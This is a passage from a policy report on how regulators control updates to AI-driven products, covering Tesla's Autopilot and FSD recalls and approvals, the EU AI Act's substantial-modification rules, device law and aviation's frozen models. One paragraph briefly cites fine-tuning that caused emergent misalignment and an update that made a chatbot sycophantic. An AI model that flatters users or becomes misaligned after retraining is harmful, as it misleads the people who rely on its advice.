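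The working group's mandate also allows it to propose a classification of updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A class for changes to a trained model could settle the question in the lane-keeping example. For instance, it could require the maker to send the authority a case-by-case comparison with the approved version whenever it retrains a model that steers or brakes the car.

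## Tesla's driver-assistance updates in the United States, Europe and China

Tesla updates the driver-assistance software in its cars over the air under three different sets of rules. In the United States it needs no permission. In the Netherlands a public authority examined the software for more than 18 months before ordinary owners could use it. In China Tesla must report an update to the government before releasing it.

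Tesla has two main driver-assistance systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the traffic with automatic steering. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, takes over many more driving tasks, but the driver has to keep watching and remains responsible. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

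### A recall delivered as an update

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts once cars are on sale. A maker whose cars have a safety defect must file a recall report and fix them. If the fault is in the software, the maker can send the fix over the air, but this still counts as a recall, with a case number, a stated defect and a public tally of repaired cars.

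In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving through a software update. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests. It also reported that Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and no injuries or deaths. The agency kept investigating because the recall didn't cover everything it was looking at.

The much larger recall of December 2023 came out of an investigation of Autopilot that NHTSA began in 2021. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role. It raised its concerns with Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023, and on December 12 the company filed its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The defect was that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse." Tesla estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled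 vehicles, the oldest built in October 2012, had this defect.

A letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists the five parts of the fix:

- Drivers could choose to turn Autopilot on with a single pull. With this option, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- Away from highways, the car checked the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic controls.
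- The car watched the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

All five change how the car supervises the driver, and none retrains the model that interprets the road, so they are the kind of update whose effects should be easiest to predict. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 vehicles (98.8% of those recalled) had the fix by January 2026.

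### Judging a fix that keeps changing

That tally counts installations and does not measure whether anyone drove more safely. By May 2024, less than five months after the recall, NHTSA had opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked.

NHTSA's preliminary count was 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally canceled the steering while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA also covered the camera that watches the driver in tests at its own center, and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the fix. The single-pull option was off by default on cars already on the road, and a driver could turn it on or off while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had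 "tried to do the least possible remedy."

Twenty crashes mean little without the distance driven, so NHTSA asked Tesla for its weekly mileage with Autopilot on and the fix installed, with Autopilot on and no fix, and with Autopilot off. Comparing crashes per mile in the first two categories would show the effect of the fix if the cars and drivers were otherwise alike. But the update reached almost the whole fleet. Updating cars quickly protects people sooner, but it leaves few cars for comparison, and those are probably unusual, for example because they rarely go online.

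The alternative is to compare the fleet before and after the recall, but later updates complicate that comparison. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity and timing of the closer monitoring, which was part of the fix. It had also released updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems before the recall, but Tesla left these updates out of it. If loss-of-grip crashes then became rarer, the cause might be the recall, the wet-road update or a dry spring.

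NHTSA responded by asking Tesla for evidence on each change separately. For the single-pull option, Tesla had to explain how it had tested the design on people, whether it had predicted a percentage reduction in crashes, and how each later modification affected the option's effectiveness. For updates outside the recall, the agency asked for the expected and actual reductions in crashes and Tesla's reasons for not filing a recall. It also asked for the software version in each car and the date the owner installed the fix, so its analysts could match crashes to versions.

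Crashes are too rare to show whether each software version is safer than the last. The 20 crashes NHTSA identified happened in under 21 weeks, or about one a week. Suppose the old software would also have produced one a week and the fix prevents 30% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at 95% confidence, NHTSA would need enough driving to have produced about 58 crashes under the old software, which takes more than a year. If Tesla adjusted the monitoring every two months, each version would cover only enough driving to have produced about nine. NHTSA could measure the combined effect of all the versions, but to assess any single one it would have to rely on track tests and Tesla's engineering explanations.

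American rules also raise the question of whether a change is material. A maker must file a recall if an update corrects a safety defect, but not if it merely improves the product. A change to wet-road handling could count as either, and the maker decides first, much as a European carmaker first decides whether an update affects its type approval. In the United States, however, NHTSA can later demand the engineering documents and legal reasoning behind the decision, and it publishes the demand.

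### The investigations of 2025 and 2026

The inquiry into the recall covered Autopilot and explicitly excluded FSD. NHTSA has since opened two investigations of FSD, both summarized in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road-safety organization. The 2025 investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The other, which NHTSA escalated in 2026, concerns whether the system detects when glare or another problem impairs its cameras and warns the driver. Both were still open in June 2026, according to ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*.

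These FSD cases are harder than the Autopilot recall because they concern what the learned system itself does at a red light or in low sun. The Autopilot investigation took more than two years to produce a recall. If an FSD case takes as long, Tesla may have replaced the version that ran the lights well before the agency reaches a conclusion. The retrained model might have solved the problem, or solved it at most intersections and made it worse at a few. NHTSA would then need new tests and new crash data to decide whether a defect it proved in the old version still exists in the new one. Tesla does not have to run both versions on the same intersections and report which ones got worse unless NHTSA orders it to.

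### What the Dutch authority tested

European owners had to wait for the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, to approve FSD, which it did on April 10, 2026. FSD didn't fit the existing rules, so Tesla used an exemption for new technology. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the applicant has to show that the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. Some exemptions were for particular functions, such as hands-free driving off motorways and adapting the car's speed to traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. Others were needed because the rules are written for separate systems with separate functions, while FSD is a single "end-to-end" system.

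According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in city traffic and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. It also compared data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without it. Its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

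Even so, 1.8 million kilometers is a short distance for measuring rare events. If a certain kind of crash never happened in that distance, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than once every 600,000 kilometers on average. The comparison may also have favored FSD. Traficom notes that in Finland, Tesla's own drivers did the trial driving under its test permits. If the same was true elsewhere, the comparison was between professional testers using FSD and ordinary owners driving without it.

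In April, RDW said that strict driver monitoring made FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems. By June it claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe," the standard the exemption requires. ETSC had asked RDW in April to publish its evidence, including how quickly hands-off drivers react. RDW replied in general terms in June that it can't always disclose details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

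A Reuters investigation, which Nieuws.nl (2026) summarized in June, found that Tesla had made its safety figures look better than they were. Infrastructure minister Vincent Karremans acknowledged in the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the figures were open to question but said RDW had not relied on them, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. He would not promise to publish the research.

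### What was granted

The approval is a European type approval, valid for now only in the Netherlands. Other EU countries may recognize it on their own, and ten member states in all had approved the system by early November, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). EU-wide approval needs a qualified majority, including at least 15 countries, in a committee of member states. Traficom expected that vote in October. It may now take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

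If the committee votes yes, the European Commission would also have to adapt the regulations to the new technology, after which any maker could use it. Traficom expects the change to take about two years. BMW and Ford's advanced assistance systems followed the same sequence, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026). They got exemptions in 2024 and now have a regulation of their own. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, ETSC objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and in practice decides European policy on hands-off driving when it votes on one company's product.

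As a condition, RDW required Tesla to submit its mandatory safety reports monthly instead of yearly.

### A new speed cap and a new model

The approval had one public test of change control in its first seven months. FSD let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Germany made its support in the EU vote conditional on a 10% cap and a new name. Tesla requested the changes, and RDW approved them on November 3, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. According to the Chinese report, RDW expected no unintended effects on how the car drives, concluded that the original approval still applied without amendment, and informed the nine other countries.

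The European procedure should work this way, and this update was easy to assess. Lowering a speed cap only removes speeds the driver could previously choose, so an engineer can list the affected situations, as with a brake.

Retraining the model is much harder to assess, and RDW doesn't mention it in either of its two explanations of the approval. Under Regulation 156, Tesla would first judge whether the update may affect the approval. The usual check of dependencies between systems would find little, because a single system handles all the driving tasks in FSD. Training it on more Dutch roundabouts could change how it overtakes on a Finnish country road, so Tesla would probably have to apply for an extension after every retraining.

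RDW would then have to choose how much of its examination to repeat. Tesla could hardly update the system if each new version needed another 3,000 hours of testing, but if RDW repeated none of it, its evidence would describe a model the cars no longer use. The size of a change would not be enough to decide how much to repeat, though some changes are clearly large. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that the approved software was version 2026.3.6 and that Tesla was preparing a model with ten times as many parameters.

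A cheaper test would replay recorded European driving through both versions and have experts review the moments where their driving decisions differ. A replay can't show how other road users would have reacted to the new decision, so RDW would still need some road tests of the situations where the versions differ most. The monthly reports would also help if Tesla breaks them down by software version. RDW's decision would matter well beyond the Netherlands, since the other countries that recognized its approval were informed of the November changes after the Dutch had assessed them.

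### China's filing rules

China tightened its existing rules on vehicle updates in 2025. On February 25, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approval, recall and over-the-air updates for cars with driver assistance, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The notice took effect on February 28. Carmakers have to test and report on safety features and submit details of their updates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. On April 16, the industry ministry called in nearly 60 representatives, mostly from large carmakers, to go through the filing requirements, SMM reported.

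Accounts differ on how much control this gives the government. *China cracks down on 'Smart Driving' claims in Car Ads* (Nigam, 2025) describes a requirement for government approval before any update that changes how a car drives, introduced after a fatal crash of a Xiaomi electric sedan in March 2025. Other accounts mention only filing. From a filing, the ministry learns that a new version exists and what the maker says about it. An approval requirement also lets officials hold the update back and ask for a comparison with the old version.

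In August 2025, China's market regulator published draft rules that would require companies to file an update before releasing it, according to Ge (2025) in *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates took effect on January 1, 2026 (*Smart Car OTA Industry Report, 2025-2026*).

China also treats an update that fixes a defect as a recall. The ministry requires the company to stop making and selling the defective cars immediately, according to a statement quoted by Just Auto. This gives a carmaker a strong reason to describe a fix as an improvement. Filing could help, because the ministry would at least have the maker's description on record if the same fault was later found in a crash.

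The rules' effect on Tesla is hard to isolate. Just Auto mentions a Tesla update in China, with automatic lane changes, but it dates from about the time the notice appeared, too early to show how the rules affected later updates. Measuring a delay would require knowing when Tesla finished each version, when it filed and when it could release it. Tesla may also have released a version later in China than in the United States because it had less Chinese driving data to train on or because it put another market first.

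### Delay, evidence and harm

| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first release | No official approval | More than 18 months of examination |
| Wait before an update | None | None if the maker judges that the approval is unaffected, otherwise until RDW has assessed it |
| Evidence made public | Defect reports, crash counts, test findings, the agency's questions | The amount of testing, but not the detailed results |
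| Harm found afterward | At least 13 fatal crashes in the Autopilot investigation, and 20 crashes after the fix | No relevant incident that required RDW to intervene, April to November 2026 |

China fits only into the second row, since an update there has to wait for the filing and perhaps for approval. The filing goes to a ministry, so buyers and researchers learn nothing from it unless the ministry publishes it.

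Dutch approval took a long time at first but much less time for an update. RDW approved the new speed cap less than four weeks after Tesla's change of name became public, though Tesla may have applied before then. This supports the idea that an authority can examine a product thoroughly once and then deal quickly with small changes.

The United States has no check before release, but it has put far more on the public record. NHTSA disclosed in a public letter that Tesla altered part of its fix and that the agency's tests found no change in the warnings. The Dutch authority, RDW, has disclosed how many hours it tested FSD but not what went wrong during the tests. An authority that examines a maker's confidential files may see more than NHTSA does, but the public cannot check its conclusion.

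The lower recorded harm in the Netherlands doesn't yet show that the Dutch approach succeeded. By mid-June nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers there with the approved system, without what RDW calls relevant incidents. If the software stayed the same throughout, this shows with 95% confidence that such incidents happen less than once in 8 million kilometers, but fatal crashes are much rarer than that. The Dutch fleet was also only about 2% of the size of the American recall and had been driving with FSD for under ten weeks. Even if all 13 American fatal crashes had happened within two years, the same rate per car would predict only about 0.02 fatal crashes in the Netherlands over those weeks.

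By late November RDW's assurance had narrowed slightly. TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reports that the authority had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April, which does not rule out incidents that it reviewed without acting on. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no counterpart to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently. Fewer problems may be known in Europe partly because fewer people are looking for them.

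Tesla's record can't show which regime is safest. RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, and the American crash figures above are mostly about Autopilot, an older and simpler system. Roads, drivers, years on the market and the definition of a reportable incident also differ. Tesla's record can't show how the rules affect other carmakers either. Tesla relies on over-the-air updates and a single end-to-end system, while a carmaker with separate, rarely updated functions might find Regulation 156 easy to follow and recalls a minor concern.

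On March 31, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board found that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise assistance system had contributed to two fatal crashes in the United States. BlueCruise already had approval for hands-off motorway driving in several European countries.

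## The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across most of the economy, sets one general test for when an update makes an assessed system count as a new product. Like the FDA's plans, the test exempts changes the maker specified in advance. The rules that give the test legal effect start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has yet had to rely on it.

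The substantial modification test matters for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes such as hiring, scoring exams or deciding on credit. Others are high-risk because they are products that already need an independent check under EU law, such as many medical devices, or are safety components of such products. The Act exempts military systems and leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle rules such as Regulation 156.

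### Assessment before sale and after a change

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those for risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, assess themselves. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they follow official technical standards in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether products comply with EU law. Medical devices follow the assessment procedure in device law.

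The provider must do a new assessment after a "substantial modification," even if the same customer keeps using the system. Article 3(23), which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defines the term as a change after sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment." The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

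A provider can't easily tell whether a change that causes 20 regressions in 1,000 cases "affects" compliance, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure. The closest benchmark is the accuracy the provider declared in the instructions for use. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, is broader than the definition. It includes changes that "may affect" compliance, and its examples are a new operating system or software architecture. Retraining may nearly always affect accuracy, so under that wording almost every unplanned retraining would count as a substantial modification.

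Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that under the EU's general guide to product rules, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification left unchanged. This does little to reduce testing for a retrained model, because no part of it is clearly unchanged by the update.

### Planned changes

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, a description that fits the Navy's continually learning camera system better than a typical commercial product with a locked model.

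Providers would therefore have to rely on the definition itself for most retraining. The definition excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, and it oddly requires less than the exception does. A provider might argue that writing "we will retrain the model regularly" is enough planning, but documenting the limits as thoroughly as the exception requires would be safer.

Schnurr's main example is software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose the vendor plans to retrain it every year on the latest twelve months of applications. The documentation requires the software to shortlist at least 85% of qualified applicants, with the rates for men and women no more than 5 percentage points apart. The vendor tests it on equal numbers of male and female applicants.

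| Qualified applicants shortlisted | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 92% |
| Women | 86% | 84% |
| All | 86% | 88% |

The retrained version performs better overall, but the 8-point gap between men and women exceeds the documented limit. The change therefore doesn't count as planned, and the vendor has to either fix the model or justify the gap in a new assessment. If the documentation had set only the overall limit, the vendor could have released the same version without a new assessment.

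Since hiring software doesn't have to be assessed by a notified body, the vendor sets the limits on later changes, decides whether an update stays within them and does any new assessment itself. National authorities can demand the documents and order corrections only after the sale, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes beforehand.

Schnurr works through several other changes to the same software, and most of them have no clear answer:

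| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings | Unclear, since the risk may shift although the code and the data stay the same |
| The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises | Unclear, since the purpose expands but stays within hiring |
| The vendor moves to a newer base model, which changes accuracy significantly | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |
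| The retailer also uses the software to judge staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Likely |

### When the buyer becomes the provider

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the software on its own performance reviews and attendance records to recommend staff for promotion. The vendor assessed it for ranking outside applicants, so the intended purpose has changed. Under Article 25, whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system. The retailer would have to document the system, check its training data, monitor it in use and carry out a conformity assessment, although it may know little about how the original model works.

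The vendor stops being the provider of that version but has to help the retailer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor that refuses can be fined. The list does not mention the vendor's training data or test cases, which the retailer would want to find regressions. According to Schnurr, the retailer has no direct duty to tell the vendor about the modification.

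A company can also become a provider without training a model. If the retailer uses a general chatbot to build a tool that filters CVs and returns a ranked list, it becomes a provider because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether the retailer becomes one if HR staff only ask the chatbot to summarize CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. The chatbot's vendor can avoid the duty to help the new provider by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that this exemption doesn't apply to a separate duty to agree in writing on what information a supplier will provide, so the two rules may conflict.

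### General-purpose models and training compute

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have their own rules. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model becomes an AI system only when combined with other components, such as a user interface. The model's provider must document it and give companies that build on it the information they need.

A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether training the modification took more than a third of the compute, or number of calculations, used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead,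 about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the most powerful class of models and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

Compute has advantages as a legal test. A company can calculate it before training starts from the number of chips, their approximate speed and how long they will run, without test cases or any judgment about which behaviors matter. For example, 1,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 10^24 operations in 30 days, which is below the higher threshold.

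Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. For a given model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text. Suppose a model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a company fine-tunes it once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The fine-tuning uses about one five-millionth of the original compute, yet fine-tuning on that many examples caused emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' experiment. To reach the one-third threshold, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens. It could also train on that much text similar to the original data and change the model's behavior very little.

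The guidelines also treat later development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. Under that approach, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model sycophantic, would not have created a new model.

The threshold is easier to defend as a way of deciding who has to do the paperwork. A test based on behavior would force every small company that fine-tunes a model to examine everything the model can do. If the company uses the fine-tuned model for hiring, the high-risk rules apply anyway. But a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer-service chatbot will usually stay below the threshold and outside the high-risk rules, even if the fine-tuning has made the model's advice worse.

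### How detailed the limits must be

The Act requires a description of predetermined changes but does not specify how precise it must be. A provider could promise "accuracy within 5 points of the original" or set a limit for each group of applicants and each type of job. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because a provider that defines the initial assessment broadly will have to repeat it less often. Broad limits should need more evidence, because the provider has to show that the system would be acceptable anywhere within them.

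Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still forthcoming when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He suggests that the guidelines combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. He also wants them to exclude routine updates, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. That would benefit companies that update AI products, and CERRE's members Apple and Microsoft gave the project support or input, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's conclusions. He recognizes that many small losses can add up, as the Fibresolve example showed for non-inferiority tests, and proposes checking periodically whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification.

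Updating one system can also cause harm through another that nobody has changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one vendor's software to score patients' risk before surgery. A second vendor's software monitors patients on the ward afterward and uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first vendor retrains its model on more recent patients, within its documented limits, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. The ward software was tested with the old scores and may now raise alarms at the wrong moments. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification, and the Act does not settle which vendor has to detect the problem.

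Providers often give some users a new version to compare it with the current one, which can reveal faults that stored test cases miss. The Act exempts testing before release but not testing in real-world conditions. A trial inside a product already on sale might therefore count as deploying the modified system, and the provider might need a new assessment before it has the trial's results.

### Medical devices under two laws

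Under EU medical-device law, a maker generally needs its notified body's approval for a change to a certified design that could affect safety or performance. A transitional rule lets devices certified before the current Medical Device Regulation stay on sale only if their makers make no "significant changes" to the design or intended purpose. EU device authorities have published a flowchart and examples of software changes that do and do not count as significant. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for the AI Act's guidelines.

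The AI Act also uses "significant change" in its rule for systems already on the market. According to Recital 177, the phrase there means the same in substance as "substantial modification." This applies only within the AI Act, so "significant change" can mean different things in the two laws.

Suppose a company retrains software that detects lung disease on X-rays, within limits it documented at the start. The AI Act does not treat the update as a substantial modification. But the update could still affect diagnostic performance, so the company may have to wait for its notified body's approval under device law. In that case, the Act's exception for planned changes would save the company little time.

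By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law and similar product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. It may limit the articles on accuracy and data, among others, but not Article 43, so the duty to reassess a system after a substantial modification will remain.

Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, consider device makers that build on another company's general-purpose model. The supplier may retrain the model, and a supplier outside the EU may also fail to provide the documentation that the Act requires. The device maker then bears the full legal burden and may have no contractual way to get the documentation. Khan and Saeed recommend that buyers make the documentation a condition of purchase.

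### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared by then, the one on quality management.

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
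| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| Most other rules, including transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

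The amendments delayed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The duty to reassess a modified system is in Article 43, in the fifth section, so it was not formally postponed. But a provider has nothing to assess until the delayed sections apply, because they contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements that an assessment checks and the rule that turns a buyer into a provider.

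From December 2027, certain organizations that use listed high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using them, and update that assessment if relevant elements change. The Commission is taking comments on a template until January 15, 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private companies without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

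A vendor whose software went on sale before the rules applied has a reason not to retrain a drifting model, because retraining could require a new assessment. The main way to avoid one is to have planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, since planned changes do not count as substantial modifications. This software never had an initial assessment, so the vendor cannot use that exemption.

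## How the regimes differ and which change control suits AI

An approval can cover one fixed version of a product, a range of future changes, or the maker's procedure for changing it. Some products go on sale with no official approval. Which of these arrangements applies largely determines what an authority learns about an update, and whether it learns this before or after people start using the updated product.

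### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What the approval covers | Who first decides whether a change is material | Evidence before an update | Evidence afterward | Power to stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One frozen version | Maker, under the authority's supervision | Safety assurance of the new version | Fault and incident reports | Authority can ground aircraft |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon within a described scope | Program office | Tests of safety features, legal review | Monitoring of inputs and environment | Department can withdraw the weapon |
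| FDA plan | One version and a list of future changes | Maker | Passing scores set in the plan | Adverse event reports | FDA can seize devices or go to court |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | One version and the changes planned with it | Provider | Provider's own assessment, or a notified body's for some systems | Provider's monitoring | National authorities can order corrections |
| UN Regulation 156 | The maker's update procedure, with separate approvals for each function | Maker | Maker's tests, plus the authority's review if an approval is affected | Audit of sampled records | Authority can withdraw the certificate |
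| Software Acquisition Pathway | Plans and a release pipeline | Program office | Automated tests, security scans, benchmarks | Benchmark monitoring, yearly user assessment | Department controls its own software |
| Pentagon's 30-day target | Access to a vendor's service | Vendor, unless the contract gives the buyer a say | Whatever testing fits in 30 days | Usage and speed metrics | Vendor, or the department if the contract allows |
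| Chinese car rules | The car, with a filing for updates | Maker, which has to file in any case | Test reports and the filing | Recall reports | Ministry can halt production and sales |
| US car rules | Nothing in advance | Maker | Maker's own tests | Crash data, investigations | NHTSA can force a recall |

In every row, the organization that wants to release the update is also the first to decide whether it is material. That organization knows the product best, but it saves time and money by calling a change minor. The regimes differ mainly in who can challenge the decision later. A UN authority audits some of the maker's records. NHTSA can demand the engineering documents and publish its demand, and the FDA can check the maker's files against a plan it has already read. The Pentagon's program offices answer to their own department, whose independent testers have lost most of their staff.

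An agency with the power to stop an update may still lack the information it needs to use that power. More than two years passed between NHTSA opening its Autopilot investigation and the recall, and no Pentagon rule sets how far performance can decline before a program must switch off its software.

### Aviation's frozen models

Aviation authorities have so far taken the strictest approach. The main American document is the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first released in August 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which engineers train offline and which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. According to JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*, the maker of a learned AI system has to complete safety assurance of that specific model before anyone uses it.

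The FAA's main worry about learning AI is that it "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken the safety the maker originally showed, as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The agency holds the designer and developer, not the AI, responsible for meeting the requirements. That principle is hard to apply to a model that adapts in flight, because no designer has examined the version that is flying. A maker can retrain a learned model on the ground, but the retrained version is a new model that needs its own assurance.

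Existing methods also fit learned models badly. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that standard software practice has no requirements for the part of a system that learns from data. Engineers normally trace each requirement to particular lines of code, then test until every part of the code has run. They can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights, and a single test image can run nearly every neuron, which counts as complete coverage but shows almost nothing about whether the network works correctly.

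Testing alone can't show that a system is as safe as an airliner needs it to be. Authorities expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula for failure-free trials, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years. Authorities therefore rely on how engineers built the system and on backups that limit the damage one faulty part can do. If the model changes in service, the safety case based on that engineering may no longer apply to the aircraft.

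The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has taken a similar position. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers models that developers freeze before approval. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which cover systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2) (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). The proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

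Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA hopes to gain experience first with experimental aircraft and small drones, where it accepts a lower level of assurance than for scheduled passenger flights. The agency is also paying for research on new methods. In a 2026 report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE companies, apply an approach called Overarching Properties to aerospace systems that contain AI. It requires the maker to show that it defined the right behavior, that the product behaves that way, and that anything else the product does is acceptable. The last would be the hardest to show for a retrained model, because training has side effects.

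### One update under every rule

Suppose a camera-based detector misses too many targets in snow, so its maker retrains it on 50,000 new winter images. The maker then runs the old and new versions on 2,000 test images that each contain a target.

| Test images | Found by old version | Found by new version | Newly found | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer (1,000) | 960 | 945 | 10 | 25 |
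| Winter (1,000) | 820 | 930 | 125 | 15 |
| All (2,000) | 1,780 | 1,875 | 135 | 40 |

The overall detection rate rises from 89.0% to 93.8%. The new version is much better in winter and slightly worse in summer. What the maker has to do next depends on the product that contains the detector.

If the detector helps pilots find the runway, the maker has to repeat the safety assurance for the new model before any aircraft uses it. The maker can probably reuse its evidence on the camera and the display, but it has to address the summer result.

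If the retrained detector is part of an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 calls for tests of whether the retraining has degraded critical safety features and, read literally, also requires a new legal review. Senior officials have to approve the weapon again only if winter use or the new model takes it substantially outside what they approved. If the detector is part of a targeting aid on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the program office can include it in the next regular release. The office does not have to send it back to independent testers, because its average on the required benchmark has gone up.

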